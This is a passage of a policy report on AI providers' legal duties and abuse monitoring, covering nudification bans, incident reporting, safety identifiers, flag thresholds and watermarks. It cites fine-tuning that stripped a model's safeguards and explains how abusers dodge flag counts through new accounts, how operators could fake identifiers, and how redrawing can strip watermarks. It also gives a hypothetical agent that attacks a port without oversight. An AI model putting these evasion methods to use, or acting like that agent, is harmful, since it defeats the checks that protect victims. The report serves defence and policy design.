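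The fashion-preview app from the earlier example is illegal because of its purpose. A general photo editor is legal if its safeguards are good enough. These safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that the company has seen or that people have reported. An editor with a decent filter on launch day could become illegal if its operator ignored complaints. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

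It is less clear whether the ban applies to a company that only rents out a model. The ban covers AI systems, and under a recital to the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A provider can argue that only the app operator sells a system. A regulator could reply that an image-editing API with its own filters and instructions is already a system. The ban is only days old, so neither argument has been tested. But an operator that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover will prefer a model that refuses these requests, so many providers will have a commercial reason to build the filter even if the ban doesn't apply to them.

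The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to banned practices, so a nudify system is illegal even if its maker gives it away. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so the ban does not cover a person who makes a fake nude for private reasons, and that case is left to national criminal law.

#### Minnesota's stricter wording

Minnesota's ban on nudifying images, signed in May 2026, was the first of its kind in the United States. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, application, software, program or other service from letting users nudify images with it or doing so on their behalf. To nudify means to show an intimate body part that the original image did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to an identifiable individual. The law also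 prohibits advertising such a service.

The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If the 300 flagged requests to the fashion-preview app had each produced a nude picture, the maximum penalty for that week would have been $150 million. A person shown in a picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

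Unlike the EU's rules, Minnesota's law makes no exception for consent or for companies with good safeguards. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law could cover people who edit photos of themselves. A provider whose filter stopped 99.9% of a million nudification requests would still produce 1,000 illegal pictures. Under the EU's rules, the same filter would be strong evidence in the provider's favor.

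The law may well cover a model provider, although it mentions neither developers nor APIs. A hosted model is plausibly "software" or an "other service" that the provider controls. When an app forwards a customer's photo to be nudified, the provider's computers alter it, which looks a lot like nudifying an image on behalf of a user. The provider's best argument is that its user is the app operator, and that the operator is the one who lets the public nudify images. This argument is not very strong, because the law does not define "user" or limit it to members of the public. Even if the operator is the user, the provider has still let a user nudify images with its service.

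A provider might also rely on the law's exemption for tools that require technical skill. In *Act Summary*, Davis and Pampuch (2026) describe the requirement as the substantial application of technological or artistic skill by a human creator who directs and controls the output. The exemption probably protects ordinary photo-editing software, because an artist would have to paint a body by hand. Writing code to connect an app to an API also takes skill, but the programmer does it once and doesn't shape each picture. The exemption more plausibly covers an open-weight model that someone must retrain before it will produce nudes.

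#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It complained of "$500,000-per-image strict liability and no safe harbor" and said it would have to restrict Grok's image editing. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an earlier version of the bill but came to believe that the final one did not strike the right balance between free speech and remedies for victims. The state responded that it needed the law to combat a "staggering amount" of CSAM from products like Grok's.

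On September 4, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, put the law on hold while xAI's challenge continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So no court has explained whether the law is constitutional or whether it covers a company that supplies a model to someone else's app.

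The outcome of the challenge may depend on how much harmless activity Minnesota's law prohibits. A narrower law could, like the EU's, make an exception for consent and protect companies that take reasonable precautions. Adding these exceptions would barely weaken Minnesota's law, because an app that advertises fake nudes of "anyone" would qualify for neither.

#### The UK's focus on purpose

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools. In January 2026, after the Grok episode, it said it would do this through the Crime and Policing Bill and that the offence would target tools designed to make intimate images without consent. The same bill contained an offence for AI models optimised to create CSAM. A separate offence, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, covers the person who makes or requests a fake intimate image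 of an adult.

An offence that depends on a tool's design would cover a nudify app but may not cover a general model that can produce the same pictures. It could still apply to a provider that retrains a model for such an app. Companies that supply the British market should check the final wording and start date of each offence, because Parliament can amend a bill and ministers often bring offences into force later.

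### Incidents that happen at a customer

Some laws require model providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 55 of the AI Act requires this for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the systemic risks and protect the models from theft.

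An incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Because indirect harm counts, a provider can't ignore a death just because it involved a customer's app.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Once they know their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The code also suggests that they look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media, and give app operators and users a way to report them. This is useful because providers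 rarely hear from victims directly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. They also include deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from losing control of one.

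SB 53's reporting duty isn't limited to incidents in the developer's own products. Suppose a logistics company uses a model as an agent, and the agent attacks a port's computers without meaningful human oversight, causing $1.2 billion of damage. The developer would have to report the attack even though its customer was running the agent. If the damage were $50 million, or if a criminal had closely directed the agent, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it under the catastrophic-risk rule. The law doesn't require customers to tell the developer about incidents, so a developer that wants to know about them would need to require this in its contracts.

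New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it covers disasters, and the fake nude of the office worker's colleague and the false invoices would fall far below either law's threshold. These laws therefore can't substitute for a programme that handles ordinary abuse.

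### Software components in the EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU is also changing what victims can recover in court. Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules. A directive works through national legislation, so victims may have to wait if their country passes its law late.

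The directive treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, so a provider can't avoid its rules by calling an API a service. In the United States, whether software counts as a product is still unsettled. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A model in another company's app fits the directive's definition of a component, which includes intangible items. The app's manufacturer is liable if the app is defective. The component's manufacturer is also liable if a defect in the component made the app defective and the app's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to someone else doing so. A component manufacturer has a defense if the component's defect came from the app's design or from the app manufacturer's instructions. A model provider could use this defense if the manufacturer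 of a companion app instructed the model to discourage a teenager from seeking help, but not if the model did so in every app.

Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability is joint and several, so in the earlier $10 million example a liable provider could owe the full amount if the operator went bankrupt. A company also can't reduce its liability to a victim by contract or by pointing out that a third party contributed to the harm.

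The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not help a business that pays a false invoice. The victim of a fake nude might have a claim if a doctor diagnosed a psychological injury. She could argue that an image editor without the safeguards the AI Act requires is defective. Courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. This would be a new argument, and a court might decide that the nudify ban is not that kind of rule.

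### Who must do what

The table summarises these duties. Minnesota's law is on hold, and "possibly" marks questions that no court has settled.

| Company or person | EU AI Act | EU Product Liability Directive | Minnesota's nudify law | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Documentation for app operators; incident reports for the most capable models; the nudify ban for its own apps and possibly its API | Liable for a defective component that makes the app defective | Possibly covered | Developers of the largest models must report critical incidents, including those at customers |
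| App operator | The nudify ban; later, full duties for high-risk apps | Liable for the whole app, including the model | Covered | No duty to report |
| Cloud host | Later, a written agreement with high-risk customers that use its services as a component | Possibly liable if its service is a component | Possibly covered | No duty unless it also develops such a model |
| Distribution platform | No duty for merely hosting an image; other EU laws apply | Rarely liable | Covered only if it offers or advertises a nudify tool | No duty |
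| End user | No duty for personal use | Not liable as a manufacturer | No penalty under this law | No duty |

Most of the duties in the first two rows depend on what a company sells, so a company that sells both a model and an app has both sets. The EU also requires marks on AI-generated content, and several countries have rules on reporting child sexual abuse material and taking down abusive images.

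### Competing proposals in Washington

In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under this proposal, states could no longer regulate AI development or penalise developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. They could still enforce general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that the White House also warned against open-ended liability in child-safety rules.

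The proposal responds to a real problem. A provider with customers in all 50 states could face 50 different definitions of an illegal image, and under penalties like Minnesota's, one badly drafted definition could be costly. But a rule about third parties is hard to apply to generative AI, because the model's design and the user's request together produce the output. Tran (2026) makes this criticism in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation.

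Tran compares different kinds of state law. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users in crisis. An operator without one breaks the law whatever its users do, so this duty would probably survive a legal challenge. A law requiring a company to keep monitoring its users, and to adapt its safeguards as their behaviour changed, would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for its users' conduct. Tran expects states to respond by writing narrow rules that are easy to defend.

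This criticism is persuasive, and it matters especially for abuse on other companies' platforms. A provider often learns of this abuse only by monitoring how people use its model, and Tran thinks states would avoid requiring that kind of monitoring. Minnesota's ban is also hard to classify. A lawyer could call it a design rule, because it restricts what products may do, or third-party liability, because the penalty increases each time a user misuses the product. The state could also defend it as child protection, which the framework allows.

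Congress could reduce the uncertainty by following the EU's ban and protecting providers that take reasonable precautions, instead of protecting them from everything that involves a third party. Courts would still have to decide which precautions are adequate, but they already decide similar questions when they assess a product's design.

In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for misuse, arguing that it would give AI companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents, Law360 reported. The group wanted the liability to cover users of advanced models as well as their makers, so an app operator could be liable alongside its model provider.

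Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn included a more detailed plan, the AI LEAD Act, in a draft bill in March. The Act would let victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective system that caused harm. A business that uses the system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The draft bill would also restrict contracts that limit liability and repeal Section 230.

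These proposals would treat the same provider very differently. If a customer's app used a provider's model to digitally undress people, and the provider had no filter, the White House's rule might block a state from penalising the provider. The AI LEAD Act would let the victim sue the provider in federal court for failing to take reasonable care.

None of these proposals is law. The framework binds nobody unless Congress acts on it, and Blackburn's text was still a discussion draft when Latham & Watkins described it in March. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, state laws continue to apply unless a court blocks them.

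### Regulating downstream developers directly

Legislators also have to decide whether rules for model providers are enough. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers this question for the EU and the UK. It defines downstream developers as people who modify another company's model, for example by training it further or connecting it to new tools. This definition excludes businesses that use a model unchanged but includes many app operators.

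They show that a modification can undo a provider's safeguards. In one experiment they describe, researchers secretly trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API to act on harmful instructions. In another, further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In a study they cite, most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

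Williams and colleagues recommend regulating providers first, because they are few and have the money and expertise to reduce risk. Downstream developers are much harder to supervise. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models alone grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, and many downstream developers are individuals or small firms. They may not know enough about the original model to test their changes properly. Williams and colleagues therefore want rules that make providers limit risky modifications, voluntary guidance for everyone, and direct rules only for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

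This order makes sense for expensive duties such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, because it would be wasteful to make 18,000 businesses repeat tests that one provider could run. The European Commission has taken a similar approach in its guidelines on the AI Act. Under them, a company that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, which very few app operators will ever do.

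The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards after release. A law that regulated only the original developers would not cover the people who turn these models into tools for abuse.

It is also weaker for simple prohibitions. The number of downstream developers matters a lot if each must write a safety report, but hardly at all if the law only forbids them to sell a nudify app, because honest businesses can comply at almost no cost. A regulator enforcing such a ban also doesn't need to know whether an operator retrained the model or just wrote a clever prompt, or to prove that a modification caused the harm. That proof is difficult, which is partly why, as the paper acknowledges, verified examples of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce.

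For ordinary abuse, legislation should therefore place direct duties on app operators sooner than Williams and colleagues suggest, provided that the duties are cheap and specific. These should add to the provider's duties, because in the mathematical model by Kleinberg, Heidari and their co-author, a weak rule for the operator alone could lead the provider to do less. A provider can also refuse a request even if the operator is anonymous, bankrupt or beyond a regulator's reach.

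## Setting conditions for customers and watching for abuse in their apps

A provider can place duties on app operators by contract, without waiting for legislation. It can also check who an operator is before selling it access, reserve risky capabilities for customers it has vetted, and run automated checks on the requests the operator's app sends. A warning from these checks is much easier to interpret if the provider already knows what the app is for.

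### Rules that bind the operator's users

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) identified 127 different prohibitions in the policies of 30 developers. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the policy of Reka, a startup, contained 15. If one provider prohibits what an operator plans to do, the operator may therefore find another provider whose policy doesn't mention it.

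End users have usually agreed only to the operator's terms, so the provider needs the operator to pass on the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers end users of products built on its Claude models and businesses that use Claude through a cloud host or an authorised reseller. Operators' duties vary by contract. Anthropic (2024) required customers who rented Claude through Google's cloud to make "reasonable efforts" to hold their own users to the policy. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, require the customer to ensure that its end users follow the API documentation. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer responsible for everything people do through the customer's app.

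No operator with 50,000 users can ensure that all of them behave. The stricter wording matters mostly because it lets the provider act without first proving that the operator was careless or that anyone broke the law. For example, OpenAI's service terms forbid customers to use its image features to reproduce a person's likeness without that person's express consent. The office worker who made a fake nude from a colleague's holiday photo would have broken this rule even where fake nudes are legal.

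Policies are much easier to write than to enforce. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce theirs, and warned that strict enforcement can block legitimate research. Someone judging a provider's programme should therefore ask how many operators it has warned or restricted under each rule, because the length of the policy reveals very little.

### Checking the customer

OpenAI's services agreement requires accurate account details and forbids customers from reselling their accounts or trading API keys. These terms don't stop a dishonest operator with a false name and somebody else's payment card. A provider can't investigate every customer, but it can require more information from the riskiest ones, such as companies whose apps edit photos of people. It could ask whether users must log in, who handles complaints and whether the company will pass access on to other businesses.

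The provider should also look at the product. The operator of the fashion-preview app might describe it innocently on a form, but its advertisements promised pictures of "anyone" without clothes, and the provider could read them in a few minutes. The provider should check again after sign-up, because an operator can change its app the day after approval.

Providers check customers most thoroughly when they relax a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets vetted customers do security work that its models would otherwise block, at three levels:

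- **Defense Access** is for people who protect systems. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply a business registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. It covers up to 75 people, and the organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices they use.
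- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme with the checks banks make on their customers. Banks learn what is normal for each customer so they can spot unusual activity, and they check riskier customers more closely. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

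A bank checks its own customers, but an AI provider's customers include app operators, who have customers of their own. Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's work on its own systems, and the organisation needs separate permission for each service it sells. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms whose staff run the model and hand over finished work, and for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet accept any product whose users can write their own prompts. OpenAI similarly bars organisations with managed workspaces from extending Trusted Access, its programme for vetted users, to customers or third parties.

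This limit is sensible because a provider that vets a security firm learns nothing about the people who will use the firm's app. But the customers who most need such an app, such as small businesses without security staff, can't for now get one with the relaxed safeguards.

### Who holds the prompts when a model is resold

Monitoring requires someone to hold the data, and who holds it has changed repeatedly for companies that rent Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. For all models before Claude Fable 5, the data stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and allowed human review. AWS now calls that arrangement a legacy mode and reviews the material itself. Customers who qualify for a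 new Anthropic scheme, described below, have zero data retention until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

On Google's cloud, by contrast, a customer who wants Claude with relaxed cyber safeguards must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. Two operators can therefore run identical apps on the same model on different clouds, with only one sending its users' words to Anthropic.

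| Route to the model | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who can read flagged material |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default terms | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Nobody after processing, except images flagged as suspected CSAM | OpenAI, for those images only |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
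| Anthropic's API, Fable 5 without an exemption | Anthropic, 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock without an exemption | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud with relaxed cyber safeguards | Shared with Anthropic | Anthropic |

AWS's and Anthropic's own pages disagree about whether there is human review on Bedrock. AWS says it already does human review there, whereas Anthropic says it limits the verification programme on Bedrock because human review is lacking. An operator whose plans depend on the answer should get it in writing from both companies.

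An operator that resells a model may also be unable to keep promises it has made to its own customers. The code editor Cursor offers models from several companies and has a Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, the company switches this mode off for requests to Anthropic's cyber-verified models and cannot honour a customer's retention settings for them.

### What zero retention removes

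A provider can still do some monitoring for abuse when a customer has zero data retention. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company still classifies each request from these customers, may stop a response partway through, and may restrict a user or a whole organisation that passes certain thresholds. OpenAI can evidently count suspicious requests without keeping their text.

The provider can't go back and read past requests. An investigator who sees that one user triggered three flags can't tell whether the user is a fraudster or an accountant. If the provider discovers a new trick in March, it can't search February's traffic for other people who used it. It may also miss abuse in which each request looks harmless on its own. An OpenAI policy manager gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later, in another,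 asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Anthropic began requiring data retention with Fable 5 for this reason, and admitted that customers would dislike the rule and might leave. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed ways to search across conversations while the customer holds the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar scheme in which logs can stay in the customer's cloud account and warnings go directly to the customer's staff. Neither announcement gives figures for how much more abuse its scheme would catch.

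Anthropic designed its scheme with banks and other large companies, whose security teams want to know if an employee or a thief is misusing their account. The scheme works well for them but would work very badly for the fashion-preview app, because the warning would go to the wrongdoer. OpenAI's version is somewhat safer in that case, since OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest operator time to leave. A provider should offer zero retention only to operators it has checked, and be especially reluctant to offer it to apps that edit pictures of real people.

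### How a safety identifier works

Whoever holds the data also needs to know which requests came from the same person. OpenAI's documentation explains how an operator can supply this information without naming anyone:

1. **The operator makes a code.** It hashes the user's email address or internal account number. The same address always produces the same code, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without seeing the address. For people who haven't logged in, the operator can send a code for the session instead.
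2. **The operator attaches the code to every request.** Codes do not carry over between OpenAI's different APIs. An app that both writes text and edits pictures must send the code to each, or OpenAI will see only half of what the user does.
3. **OpenAI sorts the requests by risk.** If it suspects a user, it may hold back a response while it runs more checks. The user sees a delay if the request passes and gets nothing if it fails.
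4. **OpenAI blocks the code.** It does this when it is highly confident of a violation. Every later request with that code returns an error, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code.

If an operator doesn't send codes that identify individual users, OpenAI can only block the whole organisation. When the operator's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. In an app with 50,000 users, 20 abusive users could therefore cause the other 49,980 to lose the service. Codes reduce this risk but don't remove it, because OpenAI may still cut off an organisation after repeated violations.

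OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are gentler. They include temporary restrictions, a way to appeal, and both human review and warnings before OpenAI restricts an individual user. This caution makes sense because a permanent block based on a mistaken suspicion is hard to justify if nobody can reverse it.

OpenAI documents these blocks mainly for suspicious biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests. The image API accepts the codes too, but the operator of a photo app shouldn't assume that OpenAI will find and block people who make fake nudes. The operator needs its own checks, and OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that can help.

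Hashing also protects privacy less than operators may expect. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. An operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation or by using a random number that it stores with the account.

### Counting flags in an app with 50,000 users

Suppose an app has 50,000 users who each make 20 requests a day, or 1 million requests in total. Twenty of the users each make 5 abusive requests a day. A classifier that automatically labels requests catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

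On a typical day, the classifier correctly flags 95 of the 100 abusive requests. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 requests. Only about 1% of the roughly 10,100 flags are correct because abuse is so rare that even a quite accurate classifier produces far more false flags than true ones. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, one day's flags would take about 340 hours.

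Safety identifiers let the provider count flags for each user. An abuser makes five abusive requests and will almost always collect at least three flags. An honest user makes 20 requests with a 1% chance of a false flag each time, so the chance of three or more is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001.

About one honest user in a thousand, or 50 people, will have three or more flags. If the provider looks only at users with at least three flags, it finds all or nearly all of the 20 abusers along with those 50 honest users, so about 29% of the people it suspects are abusers.

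| Flags needed in one day | Abusers found | Honest users flagged | Flagged users who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | About 9,100 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | About 840 | 2% |
| 3 | 20 | About 50 | 29% |
| 4 | 19 or 20 | About 2 | About 90% |

One person could review the three-flag group in a day by reading about 250 prompts. But 29% is still far too low for automatic blocking. If the provider permanently blocked everyone the three-flag rule caught each day, it would lock out nearly 1,500 honest users in a month. The provider should instead use the count to decide whom to investigate, or send the 70 codes to the operator to check, as in the invoice fraud.

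The length of the counting period matters as much as the number of flags. Over 30 days, an honest user makes 600 requests and collects six false flags on average, so a rule of three flags a month would catch about 94% of the app's honest users.

Providers also shouldn't rely on counting flags for the most serious harms. A threshold of three flags a day would let someone request two child abuse images a day without attracting attention, so a provider should review every flag for suspected child sexual abuse material. It can also refuse any flagged request immediately, however many flags the user has. In this example, refusing every flagged request would inconvenience an honest user about once every five days.

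### Where the count goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, so that one false flag does not make a second more likely for the same user. It also assumes that each code stands for one person, but both assumptions are often wrong.

#### Recycled accounts

A blocked user can open a new account with a new email address, which produces a new code with no flags. OpenAI tells operators to prevent this but leaves the method to them. An abuser can also avoid a block by sending each of five abusive requests from a different account, since an account with a single abusive request is very unlikely to reach three flags.

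OpenAI suggests that operators make users log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Cards are harder to replace than email addresses. But asking for them excludes some honest people and gives a small company sensitive data to protect, so the requirement is easier to justify for an app that edits faces than for one that corrects grammar. Apps that don't require a login have the weakest protection, because a user can often get a new session code by clearing the browser's data.

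#### False identifiers

The provider can't check a code against a real person, because the code is meant to hide that person's identity. A careless operator might send the same code for every user, so blocking one abuser would block the whole app. A dishonest operator might make up a new code for every request, so the provider would never flag the same code twice.

Both tricks show up in the provider's logs. The app in the example should produce about 50,000 codes a day with around 20 requests each. If the provider instead sees a million codes with one request each, or a single code with a million requests, it should ask the operator why. A dishonest operator could make the numbers more plausible by shuffling codes among its real users, which the provider would have trouble detecting from its logs alone.

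#### Resellers

A reseller may assign one code to each business it serves. If 100 people share a code, they would send 2,000 requests a day and trigger about 20 false flags, so every honest business would look like an abuser. The provider needs to know about the reseller before it can choose a suitable threshold.

Anthropic forbids customers from reselling or proxying access to Claude without authorisation, including through services that misrepresent which product is making the requests. The ban doesn't help Anthropic find such services, though it is useful once Anthropic has found one. Honest intermediaries can pass on the operator's codes. Vercel, for example, forwards them to Anthropic even when Bedrock or Google's cloud runs the model.

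#### Lawful security work

Errors are most concentrated among people whose honest work resembles abuse. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 users test computer systems with the owners' permission, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of these testers' requests but makes fewer mistakes with everyone else, so its overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. The three-flag rule would now catch about 480 of the testers and about 20 other honest users. Fewer than 4% of the people it flagged would be abusers, compared with 29% before, even though the classifier's overall accuracy had not changed.

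OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work. Operators can also lose access to an entire service. Nell (2025) asked for help on a Microsoft support forum after Microsoft's cloud blocked a team's OpenAI service while the team was testing prompts. The error message mentioned behaviour that might break the content policy but did not identify it. Microsoft later restored the service.

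Verification programmes help security workers whose employers can join them, but not the users of an ordinary app, because the operator can't pass its relaxed safeguards on to people who write their own prompts. For those users, the provider should measure the classifier's error rate in each line of work, not just overall. It should also have a person read flagged requests before it blocks anyone, though under zero retention only the operator can read them.

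## Tracing harmful content back to a model

A provider monitoring its own traffic looks for abuse in the requests it receives, but a victim, a platform or a hotline (a service that takes reports of abuse material) starts with a picture and has to find out whose model made it. People usually can't tell by looking, so they depend on something the provider did when its model made the picture, such as attaching a signed label, hiding a watermark in the pixels or keeping its own record. Labels and watermarks are provenance marks, which travel with the content and identify the AI system that made it.

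### Signed labels

The best-known labels follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group of AI companies, news organisations, social media platforms and publishers. They work as follows:

1. When the model makes a picture, the provider's software writes a label that names the tool and gives the time.
2. The software computes a hash of the picture and includes it in the label, which ties the label to that picture.
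3. The provider signs the label with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate, but only someone with the key could have produced it.
4. A checking tool verifies the signature and computes the hash again. If anyone has altered the picture or the label, the check fails.

A valid label is strong evidence that a particular company's software signed the file, and anyone can check it with a free public tool. The label doesn't show whether the picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that C2PA records a file's history but can't prove its authenticity. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signed history can be authentic and still omit something important. For example, an app operator might sign a picture in its own name without recording whose model it rented.

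The label's main weakness is that it is stored in the file's metadata, along with details such as the date. A screenshot creates a new file without the label, and some social media sites remove metadata when people upload a picture, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to change many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a second to detect the resulting pattern. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of earlier research, reports that SynthID's image version survives more than 99% of common edits.

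A watermark that survives common edits such as cropping and compression may still disappear if another AI model redraws the picture, and according to the survey, no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model. Someone can also forge a watermark by copying it from one picture to another, although this is difficult. A provider should therefore check its own records for a match before closing an account because of a watermark.

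A signed label holds much more detail than a watermark, but a watermark lasts longer and, if it survives, can show which company's generator made a picture. OpenAI therefore puts both on images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Pictures made through the API in another company's app then start out with OpenAI's marks, which makes them easier to trace.

The person checking also needs access to the right detector. Google offers SynthID checks through its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI has a public page that checks images, audio and PDFs for its own marks. It also lets businesses run the check through an API, so a platform could check every upload automatically. A victim who doesn't know which company to ask may have to try several tools, and may not want to upload a sexual picture of herself to any of them.

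### What happens to marks when people repost a picture

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test of marks on social media. On September 21, 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable mark. The researchers posted the files publicly on four platforms. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-generated.

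The table compares their results with an earlier 2026 test by Indicator, which they cite. Indicator used only tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so the choice of files may account for part of the difference.

| Platform | Labelled in September 2026 | Labelled in Indicator's test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested |
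| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |

Results also varied by AI tool. All four platforms labelled everything from Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, even though those files carried both C2PA labels and SynthID watermarks.

A platform's label usually shows that AI made a picture, but not whose AI it was. Tracing depends more on whether the original marks survive. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the marks, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read. This supports OpenAI's reason for using two kinds of mark. TikTok consistently added its own marks to the files it labelled. These marks show later viewers that AI was involved but may not identify the model.

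The test was small, with one account on each platform, and easier than most real cases because the researchers didn't try to hide anything. They separately examined 500 public posts. Among those found by searching for topics such as war and elections, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which (33%) had a platform's label. Neither result covers private group chats, where much intimate image abuse spreads.

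A platform may be the last company to receive a file intact, so it could help a great deal by reading the file's marks on arrival and saving what they contain before processing the file. Investigators should ask for the original from the phone of the person who made the file, because it may still carry a label that every shared copy has lost.

### Watermarks in text

SynthID's text version slightly changes the odds of each word the model might write next, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern across a whole passage. The detector needs fairly long text to work well, so it may be unreliable on a fraudulent payment request that is only a few sentences long.

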